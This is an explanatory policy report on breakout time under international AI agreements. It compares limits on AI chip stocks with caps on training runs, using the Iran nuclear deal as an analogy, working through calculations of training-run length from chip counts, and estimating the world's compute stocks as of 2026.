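# Breakout time from an AI agreement: limits on chip stocks compared with caps on training runs

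## What is breakout time, and what does each kind of limit restrict?

Breakout time is how long a state or firm would need to produce what an agreement forbids, counted from the day it decides to abandon the agreement. The term comes from nuclear arms control, and writers on AI have borrowed it for agreements that would restrain frontier AI, where the forbidden product is a model. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at least as capable as the best that now exist. Breakout, the act of abandoning the agreement to build such a model, may be open or secret. Either way, the other parties have to notice and respond before the model exists, so an agreement that any member could defeat within two weeks gives the rest little to rely on, even if everyone complies until then.

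Most such proposals restrict computation, because training a large model takes a great deal of it and the specialised chips that supply it are expensive enough that they can be counted. A *run cap* restricts the computation that may go into any single model, but not the number of chips. A *stock limit* restricts the number of AI chips a party may hold, which limits how much the party can compute in a given time.

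Suppose Country A signs an agreement that caps training runs, while Country B signs one that limits it to ten thousand chips. A keeps buying chips until it has a million, which it uses to serve existing models to customers and train small new ones. When A leaves its agreement, those chips already have power, cooling, networking and staff, so it can start the forbidden run as soon as its engineers are ready. When B leaves, it must either find more chips or train for about a hundred times as long as A would. But if B's agreement contains no run cap, B may leave with a large model half finished, because a stock limit slows large runs without forbidding them and B could have started one years earlier.

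A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP spent on training a model, which for large models reaches 10^24 (a one followed by twenty-four zeros) and well beyond. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, people convert them to H100-equivalents to add them up. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware that matches a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training never reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called *utilisation*.

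In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 8-bit arithmetic; with 16-bit arithmetic, both times would double.

### The nuclear measure

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Centrifuges enrich uranium gas by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, to below 5% for power-reactor fuel and to about 90% for weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), breakout time depends on the country's enrichment capacity and on the amount and enrichment level of the uranium it can feed in. A country with a large stock at 60% has already done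 most of the enrichment needed to reach weapons grade.

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited both Iran's enrichment capacity and its stockpile. For ten years, Iran could install 6,104 first-generation centrifuges and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them (Arms Control Association, 2021). For fifteen years, it could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to that level. A summary from Senator Manchin's office puts the earlier stockpile at 10,000 kilograms, so Iran had to give up about 98% of it. Before the negotiations, Iran needed two to three months to produce enough material for a bomb. The deal lengthened that to at least a year for at least a decade, and American intelligence agencies repeated the one-year assessment in January 2019.

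Breakout time shrank as the deal collapsed. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The Arms Control Association estimated that breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week". Israeli and American air strikes have since left the current figure unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service, State Department officials thought that returning to the original limits would have restored less than the original year, because Iran had meanwhile learned to run better centrifuges. This has a bearing on AI, because a country that ships its uranium abroad still keeps what its engineers have learned.

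The one-year figure covered only the time needed to produce the uranium for a weapon. American analysts expected the rest of the weapon to take Iran about a year as well, in parallel. The figure also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* observes that inspectors would almost certainly have caught this, and that Iran would more probably have used covert plants. The figure therefore described a route that Washington did not expect Iran to take. Negotiators still wanted it because they could calculate it from things inspectors count, and a State Department official conceded that it had also helped sell the deal politically. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on Obama's National Security Council, said a year was chosen to leave time for an international response.

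### Where the comparison with uranium holds

Limits on AI correspond loosely to those in the Iran nuclear deal. Chips resemble centrifuges because they set the rate of work, and existing models and know-how resemble the enriched uranium stockpile because they are work already done. A limit on chip stocks resembles the deal's ceiling on centrifuges, and a cap on training runs resembles its 3.67% enrichment limit, which restricted what Iran could make with its machines. The deal needed both kinds of rule to achieve a breakout time of one year.

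The nuclear idea of breakout time does not fully carry over to AI, because training a model does not use up the chips. A kilogram of uranium goes into one weapon, but a chip that has trained one model can train another the next month. A uranium stockpile can therefore be too small for a bomb, whereas any stock of chips can train a large model if its owner can wait long enough. Even the sixteen H100s above would eventually reach 10^24 FLOP, so a ceiling on chips can only delay a large training run.

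Civilian use is also harder to separate from prohibited use with chips than with uranium. Power reactors run on uranium enriched to below 5% and weapons need about 90%, so negotiators could set a limit between the two and let Iran keep a reactor programme. The same chips, however, can serve customers or train a forbidden model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that factories make millions of AI chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have many commercial uses. A low limit on chip stocks would prevent much of that lawful use, while a cap on training runs would allow it but leave in place the chips needed for breakout.

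The most awkward difference from nuclear breakout is that nobody can say how much training compute makes a dangerous AI, whereas physicists can say how much weapons-grade uranium makes a bomb. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Scher and colleagues work, acknowledges this. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, which may be too late, so the limit has to use FLOP as a proxy. MIRI calls its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) with that much compute and the methods and data available when the agreement starts.

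An AI breakout time therefore always depends on a guess about which model would be dangerous. A training run breaks a cap of 10^24 FLOP as soon as it passes that figure, but DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, had already used about four times as much, and MIRI did not think models of that period were dangerous in the relevant sense. The time to the first violation may be much shorter than the time to a dangerous model, so a breakout time is incomplete unless it names the target model.

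### Open exit, secret breakout, and who is leaving

A party can leave openly, and many treaties provide for this with a withdrawal clause and a notice period. Two proposals for an AI agreement use the notice period for nearly opposite purposes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses it to protect the party that leaves. Under a run cap, a country outside the agreement might get enough chips for a run at the limit and begin to build the facilities, and members must be able to withdraw before that country is ready. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months in order to protect everyone else. During that year, the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, while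 the remaining members observe.

If a state honours those terms, it starts its breakout with almost no hardware, and the year of notice adds to its breakout time. But a state bent on breakout might not honour them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue nuclear weapons and now has them, although the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Scher and colleagues cite this case and admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea. A cautious estimate of breakout time should therefore leave out the notice period.

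When a breakout is secret, the *response window* is the time left after the other parties discover it, and it must be long enough for them to respond effectively. If the AI model takes ten months to build and they find out after eight, the window is two months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model of an AI pause around this case. Each country in the model asks whether it could still act in time if it discovered that the other had secretly continued development.

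A party can break out secretly by misdescribing its work on chips the inspectors know about, or by using a *hidden stock* of chips they don't know about. The kind of limit affects which is easier. Under a run cap, inspectors must distinguish forbidden training from permitted use in buildings full of legal chips. Under a stock limit, the extra chips are themselves the violation, so the cheat has to hide them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding data centres with fewer than 100 would be difficult.

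It also matters whether a firm or a state is breaking out. If a firm breaks out, a government that means to comply can cut its power, seize its chips and prosecute it. A state has no such authority above it and can commandeer what its firms own, so its breakout time depends on all the AI chips on its territory. Per-firm limits don't cap that total. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported in March that American officials were considering such a limit. The proposal was for an export rule rather than an agreement, but it is a rare real example of a limit on the number of chips. If ten firms each bought their full allowance, their government could commandeer 750,000 chips.

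### What the proposals restrict

The draft by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, is a treaty text of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its core is a cap on training runs in Article IV, which bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and the coalition's technical body then monitors them. Smaller runs are unrestricted. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. The drafters added it because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them openly, so no treaty could recall them.

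The articles on hardware mainly serve that cap. Within 120 days each party must move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility open to inspection, and must enter the chips in a register that it updates every 90 days. The threshold is 16 because, by the arithmetic above, a training run on an unregistered cluster would need two years to reach the banned size. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters that small, though a two-year run would be unprecedented and they might detect it.

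None of this sets a maximum number of chips, so a country could register ten million and comply in full. The other parties can learn from monitoring how fast a breakout could go, and may learn early that one has begun, but monitoring does not slow the breakout. The same holds for Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres during a five-year pause. In Gan's model of such a pause, the parties' computing power keeps growing throughout. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the AI Futures Project would consider adding a limit on quantity to Plan A, in the form of tradable quotas for consumer chips, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its present level.

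The closest provision to a stock limit in the MIRI draft is one optional paragraph in Article VI. It allows the United States and China to jointly limit the world's annual production of AI chips, with the stated purpose of preventing a build-up that would permit "rapid breakout". This limits how fast stocks grow but does not restrict existing stocks.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also start from a run cap, in a system they call a Compute Pause Button, but much of the enforcement happens inside the chip. A secure component counts the operations and halts the work at the permitted total, or the chip receives a licence for a fixed number of FLOP and stops when it has used them, until an outside authority renews the licence. With such a lock, Country A would still own a million chips on the day it left the agreement, but they would run only until their licences ran out, so a run cap enforced this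 way has some of the effect of a stock limit. The size of that effect depends on how long the lock would hold against a government trying to break it. Al Ramiah and colleagues think developers could deliver a version in firmware, the chip's built-in software, within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. Tamper-proof hardware needs several years of research. They also warn that a developer could split one large run into many small ones that each stay under the cap.

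| Provision | What it acts on | Effect on the chips a party holds when it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues, Article IV) | Training runs | None |
| Register of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (Article V) | Hardware, by monitoring | None, though others know where the chips are |
| Optional limit on annual chip production (Article VI) | Hardware, by number | Slows growth of the stock |
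| Surrender of clusters on withdrawal (Article XV) | Hardware, by removal | Removes the stock, if the party complies |
| FLOP caps and licences in chips (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | Training runs, through the hardware | Chips stop working, if the lock holds |
| Global chip registry | Hardware, by monitoring | None |
| Production quotas and export controls | Hardware, by number | Keeps the stock smaller |

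Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, because their design leaves existing chips in place, a country that decided to break the agreement might build superintelligence quickly and leave the others little time to stop it. If the parties instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues still chose to allow the chips, to keep the benefits of today's models, and their argument depends on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

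## How is breakout time calculated from a stock of chips?

The training run is the part of breakout time that depends most directly on chips, and four quantities determine its length. The model needs some amount of training compute, C. The party has N chips with a peak speed of s FLOP per second each, and its run achieves a utilisation of u. Together the chips get through N × s × u FLOP every second, so the run lasts

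T = C / (N × s × u)

seconds. Experiments and other steps around the run take time too, so for a party that trains from scratch T is the least its breakout time can be.

This example calculates how long a million H100-equivalent chips would take to train a model using 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks computation in AI, estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 used this much, in the largest training run the institute lists. The calculation assumes that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The 40% is a common assumption, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025) uses it to project what the leading AI company could train by the end of 2027. A million chips then deliver 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or 14.5 days.

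| Stock (H100-equivalents) | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | Time for 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 days | 42 minutes |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 3 days |
| 16 | 2,500 years | 5 years |

Country A, which kept a million chips under its run cap, could train a model of Grok 4's size in two weeks, while Country B, with its ten thousand chips, would need four years. But Country B could exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three days. The choice of target affects the calculated breakout time far more than any other input, and it is also the input people know least about.

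The formula can also be rearranged to give the largest run that a stock allows in a given time: C = N × s × u × T. Ten thousand chips can do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in one year, a quarter of Grok 4's total. Negotiators could also fix C and T and solve for N. To make a run of Grok 4's size take at least a year, they would have to limit each party to about 40,000 H100-equivalents.

A cap on training runs doesn't change this calculation. It limits C while the party complies, but a party that leaves the agreement chooses its own C, and N is the number of chips it has bought by then. Lowering the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would leave A's breakout time at almost exactly two weeks.

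The "almost" accounts for training already done. A party that can build on a model already trained with C₀ FLOP needs only the remaining C − C₀. Leaving aside models that predate the agreement, a cap of 10^24 FLOP limits A's head start to 0.2% of the run, or 42 minutes. A stock limit with no cap doesn't limit C₀, so B might leave the agreement with only one year of its four-year run remaining.

### Utilisation and precision

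Both s and u can vary for the same chip. If the million-chip run achieved 30% of the 16-bit peak instead of 40%, it would take 19.5 days, and at 50% it would take 11.7 days. Utilisation is probably lower in a hasty breakout than in a planned commercial run. Chips in different cities or from different makers spend more time waiting for data from one another, and a government that has just seized chips from its firms may face both problems. The formula also assumes that doubling N halves T, which is true only if the network can handle the added traffic.

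The precision of the numbers used in training matters more. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains, so an H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. If 8-bit training works as well for the model, every time in the table falls by half, so A needs about a week and B two years. Major AI laboratories already train this way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so a cautious estimate should assume that a party breaking out could too. Developers have little left to gain by shortening numbers further, since common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

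Together, these two inputs can change the length of B's run by a factor of about three. The run would last 5.3 years with 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, or 1.6 years with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

The chip count depends less on numerical precision than the run time does. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives about 15,800 trillion for an H100 in either format. Epoch AI instead compares chips by their 8-bit peaks, and finds that this choice rarely changes the ratio between two chips. Both methods use specifications, and real performance can differ from them, so two parties with equal stocks on paper may have rather different values of T.

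Scher and colleagues at MIRI put the run on 16 H100s at 730 days, while the table above gives five years. The difference comes entirely from s and u, because MIRI assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. With 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have to run at 100% of their peak to finish in two years, which no real run does. MIRI's assumptions therefore favour the cheat, which is appropriate for a threshold meant to catch cheats.

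In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts in full. If it counted as half a 16-bit operation, a developer could do twice as many 8-bit operations before reaching the ceiling.

The draft's definition of a cluster has a similar purpose. The 730-day figure holds only if the 16 chips work alone. A hundred such clusters, working together without losing efficiency, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they share a building, if the links between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. It also limits an unmonitored cluster to the memory of 16 H100s, 1,280 gigabytes, because training spread over many small sites needs a good deal of memory at each. The 730-day figure still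 depends on whether inspectors could detect slow links between small, scattered sites.

### Chip stocks and training runs in late 2026

Both C and N have grown since Grok 4. Epoch AI's key findings still list Grok 4 as the largest known run, but developers no longer disclose enough for anyone to be confident about later models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5. A comment on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gets the same number by applying the formula to 200,000 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation for three months. Both estimates rest on outsiders' guesses about hardware and schedules, and both are below the trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since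 2020, which would put the largest run at nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by now.

If the target is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and each chip delivers the same 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a million chips take 38 days to reach it, 100,000 take about a year, 10,000 take ten years and 16 take 6,400 years. Using 8-bit arithmetic halves these times, to 19 days for a million chips, six months for 100,000 and five years for 10,000.

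These times are longer than in the original example, but the parties have many more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. The two numbers differ because chips take weeks or months to install after delivery. The number in operation is the better value for N if a breakout must start at once.

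The total for the end of 2026 has to be extrapolated. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents in place at the end of 2025 would become 52 million a year later. Adding up shipments gives nearly the same result. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total in Voronoi's *Ranked*, so the leading designers together shipped about 4.5 million. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, 2026 would add some 33 million, for a total of 53 million. Both methods rest on Epoch AI's sales data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent sources. Dean, writing in April 2025, expected 40 million by the end of 2026.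 About 50 million seems a fair working figure.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the best-known models, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

A stock limit therefore has to define what counts as holding a chip. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic had the use of more than a million. If only ownership counted, OpenAI would have almost no stock.

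Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI shows how well outsiders can estimate N without inspections. Epoch AI took the total power capacity OpenAI had disclosed, about 1.9 gigawatts, and converted it into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services, was 1.64 million chips. The power-based estimate has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, so OpenAI's whole fleet would have needed between 6.6 and 11.6 days for a run of Grok 4's size.

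Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of China's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. A single site can therefore now hold the million-chip stock of the worked example.

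| Stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time for 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 179 days | 464 days |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | 12 days | 31 days |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 8 days | 22 days |
| China, end of 2025 | about 2 million | 7 days | 19 days |
| Five largest American owners, end of 2025 | about 14 million | 1 day | 3 days |
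| World, end of 2026 | about 50 million | 7 hours | 18 hours |

Nobody could use all the chips in the bottom rows for a single training run, because they sit in hundreds of buildings and no network connects them well enough. The times in those rows are lower limits, and a real run would take much longer. The upper rows are more realistic, and even their times are short. If the great powers agreed to a run cap today and left their chips in place, either could complete a run as large as today's largest in about a month or less, once it was ready to start. Making Grok 4's run take a year would require limiting each party to 40,000 chips, which is less than a thousandth of the world's stock.

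Hidden chips shorten breakout time far more under a low stock limit than under a cap on training runs. The same Epoch AI estimate puts the chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Those chips evaded American export controls, and an agreement with inspectors on both sides might do better. But if each country in the worked example had hidden the low figure, 290,000, Country A's run would shorten from 14.5 days to 11, and Country B's from four years to 48 days. The long breakout time under a low stock limit therefore depends on an accurate count of chips, while the time under a run cap is short either way.

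### How long can a run last?

The calculation so far allows T to be any length, even 2,500 years, but actual runs last months. Epoch AI collected training times for 38 leading language models released after 2020 and found that they had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, run lengths will reach about nine months in May 2027, which implies four to five months in mid-2025 and seven or eight now. Individual runs vary widely around the trend, and the guess of three months for Mythos is well below it.

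These peacetime run lengths are a poor guide to how long a breakout would take. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training run in eight days. Developers take months because they use most of their chips for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. Dean expected training runs to use only about a fifth of the leading company's compute in 2027. A government breaking out could use its other chips for the run too, so T for a party with many chips may be much shorter than any run on record.

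For a party with few chips, the question is instead how long a training run can usefully last. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of resources (the median is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2). Methods and chips improve during a run, so a developer who starts later can overtake one who started too early. The calculation assumes that each year methods improve threefold and hardware gives 1.35 times as much computation for the same money. An earlier version also considered growing budgets, but Epoch AI now gives these less weight because developers can add new chips to a run already under way.

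If B observed this limit, its ten thousand chips would perform 9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. B would need about 55,000 chips to finish a run of Grok 4's size in 8.6 months. On this reading, a low stock limit makes a large run too slow to be practical, so B would not start it.

The nine-month figure is hard to apply to a party under an agreement, because it assumes that developers gain by waiting. MIRI's proposal restricts research into better methods and includes an optional limit on chip production. To the extent that these rules worked, B would gain little by starting late and would lose its main reason not to begin a four-year run at once. The remaining deterrents would be the risk of discovery, which grows with every month, and the limited patience of the government that ordered the run.

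Obsolescence matters less for the same reason. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. B's run would therefore take about as long as a leading chip typically remains in use for frontier training. The chips would still work after that. Commercial developers replace them because newer chips do more computation for the same money and power, but a state that cannot buy newer chips doesn't have that option.

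Hardware failures would probably interrupt a run of several years many times without stopping it. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, most of them from faulty hardware. It still kept the system training more than 90% of the time by saving copies of the model and restarting from the last one.

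That rate is one interruption for every 2,100 days of work by a single chip. The example run needs 14.5 million chip-days however a party divides them between chips and days, so both A and B should expect about 7,000 interruptions. A would have one every three minutes for two weeks, while B would have one every five hours for four years, which is less often than Meta's engineers had to deal with them. Frequent failures are therefore mainly a problem for the party with many chips, and the formula includes them as lower utilisation.

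B may be unable to replace broken chips after it leaves the agreement. If it lost 5% of its remaining chips every year, its run would take about 4.4 years instead of 4, a delay of about five months. Losses would have to be far higher to stop the run.

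## What else must a party with many chips do before it has a frontier model?

If Country A breaks a run cap with a million chips, a training run of Grok 4's size takes 14.5 days, but the run is only part of the work. Before it, A must stop using the chips to serve customers, link them into a large enough cluster, test the model's design in smaller experiments and prepare the training data. Afterwards, A must improve the model through post-training and test whether it works. How much time these steps add depends mainly on how much A can do while it is still complying.

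### The steps around the main run

Chips that serve customers can usually train models as well, so A can free them by shutting services down. About half of OpenAI's compute served users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the rest went to research and training. If A kept half its chips serving customers, the run would take 29 days. A government that leaves the agreement openly can switch the services off, but in a secret breakout the shutdown would be hard to hide, since OpenAI alone has around a billion users.

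Linking the chips is harder, because they have to exchange results throughout the run. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4.5, a very large model released in early 2025. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute and that the software used to train GPT-4 could not have trained the new model unchanged. Early in the run, the system performed so far below expectations that the projected finish was about two years away. Engineers brought the date forward by fixing faults while the model trained.

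The GPT-4.5 project took about two years, according to Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a podcast in which the team described the work. Timewell, drawing on the same podcast, says OpenAI began large trial runs a year before the main one. Epoch AI estimates that the main run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. A's million chips could do the same computation in 4 to 17 days. The trials would not speed up as much, because engineers need to see the result of one before they can design the next.

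Preparing data takes a lot of labour, but A can do it in advance. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code, books, academic papers and news. It processed every source itself and tried to remove text that other AI systems had written. Other developers have models write some of the training text. Dean forecasts that the leading company will devote a fifth of its compute to such synthetic data in 2027. A run cap restricts neither collecting nor generating text, since collecting text is not training and the cap doesn't limit how much a permitted model writes.

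Post-training follows the main run. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces successful attempts. In its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the models they were built on. Reinforcement learning has lower utilisation than the main run. If it added 30% to A's total FLOP at half the utilisation, it would take about nine days.

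Testing need not add much time. A state breaking out of the agreement can skip the tests that protect the public and check only whether the model can do what the state needs, which might take days. Firm figures for any of these steps are scarce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training durations or dataset sizes for several of their largest models.

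### How much of the work is the final run?

Experiments use far more chip time than the runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimated, from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown investors, that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The final training runs for the models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million, or a tenth of that. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models. The documents dated from September 2024, so they included projections for the last quarter.

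Newer figures come from two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the cost of training a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also says in a Core Memory podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), that exploration gets more compute than training the final model.

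These are shares of spending. Denain and Wu warn that shares of FLOP would differ, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. But spending is the better measure for breakout time. A developer pays for a rented chip by the hour whether or not it is busy, so spending tracks chip time. If the final run takes a tenth of the total chip time, the whole job takes ten times as long as the run.

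| Final run's share of the chip time required | A (1,000,000 chips), 5 × 10^26 FLOP | A, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | B (10,000 chips), 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 14.5 days | 38 days | 4 years |
| A third | 43 days | 113 days | 12 years |
| A tenth | 145 days | about a year | 40 years |

A third is more than Denain and Wu's central estimate for any of the three firms, but it might be right for a party that copies methods others have already tested. A follower can skip many experiments by reading publications, studying a leading model's behaviour or training on its output. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three firms are too few to settle the question.

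The bottom row probably overstates what a breakout needs. OpenAI's $5 billion paid for several models, failed experiments and research towards later models, whereas A needs only one model. A can also do much of the research before it leaves the agreement, because a run cap permits any experiment that stays below it. In the bottom row, everything except the final run takes about 130 million chip-days. A could finish that work in three and a half years with a tenth of its chips, without breaking the rule. The MIRI proposal would obstruct this by restricting research and limiting monitored runs to methods that predate the agreement, but a run cap by itself would not.

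A stock limit also slows the research. B would need 36 years, using all ten thousand of its chips, to do the work that A could do in three and a half years alongside its other work.

Under the cap, A cannot practice training at frontier scale. Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as MIRI's ceiling allows. According to Lockwood, the GPT-4.5 team needed several very large trial runs even though it was aiming for only a tenfold jump. A trial with a tenth of the final compute would occupy A's chips for only a day and a half, but the engineers would then have to work out what had gone wrong.

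The claim that a run cap permits breakout in weeks therefore holds for a country that has done its research in advance and whose first large run goes well. A country that started its research on the day it left the agreement would need about five months of chip time at OpenAI's ratio. If it also had to learn to train at an unfamiliar scale, breakout could take more than a year, judging by GPT-4.5.

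### Pooling chips across firms and sites

A government can combine chips that its firms hold separately. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together they used about 6.1 million, three and a half times OpenAI's number. If one training run could use them all, it would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days.

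AI developers already rent whole data centres from one another. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. A government could order a similar transfer.

A chip limit on each firm therefore constrains a state less than the same limit on the whole country. A run of Grok 4's size would take a year with 40,000 chips, but a government that combined the 40,000-chip allowances of ten firms would finish it in 36 days.

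Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate how large a training run the United States could carry out if it pooled its chips and spent heavily on new ones. They imagine a government-initiated project that brings private AI compute under one organisation and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's peak share was 0.8%, which would be about $244 billion a year today.

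Berg and Ho estimate the size of the training run in two ways. In the first, the government spends the Apollo share for three years, four-fifths of the money goes to hardware, and each dollar buys 30% more computation every year. A 100-day run on that hardware would reach 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP at 40% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic. In the second, they extrapolate Nvidia's sales to American companies and get 27 million H100-equivalents and around 3 × 10^29 FLOP. They settle on 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and two years ahead of the trend. They expect electricity to be manageable, since the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts and American utilities planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 alone.

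Most of that result comes from several years of buying chips, so it is not a breakout time. But a government could pool chips almost at once, and Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. They assume ample money and political support, and concede that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply and that trial runs take time however much hardware is available.

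The hardware has arrived faster than projected. If the United States has 72% of the world's 50 million or so H100-equivalents, it already holds about 36 million, a year before the projected date. Part of the difference is that the projection covered only Nvidia's chips.

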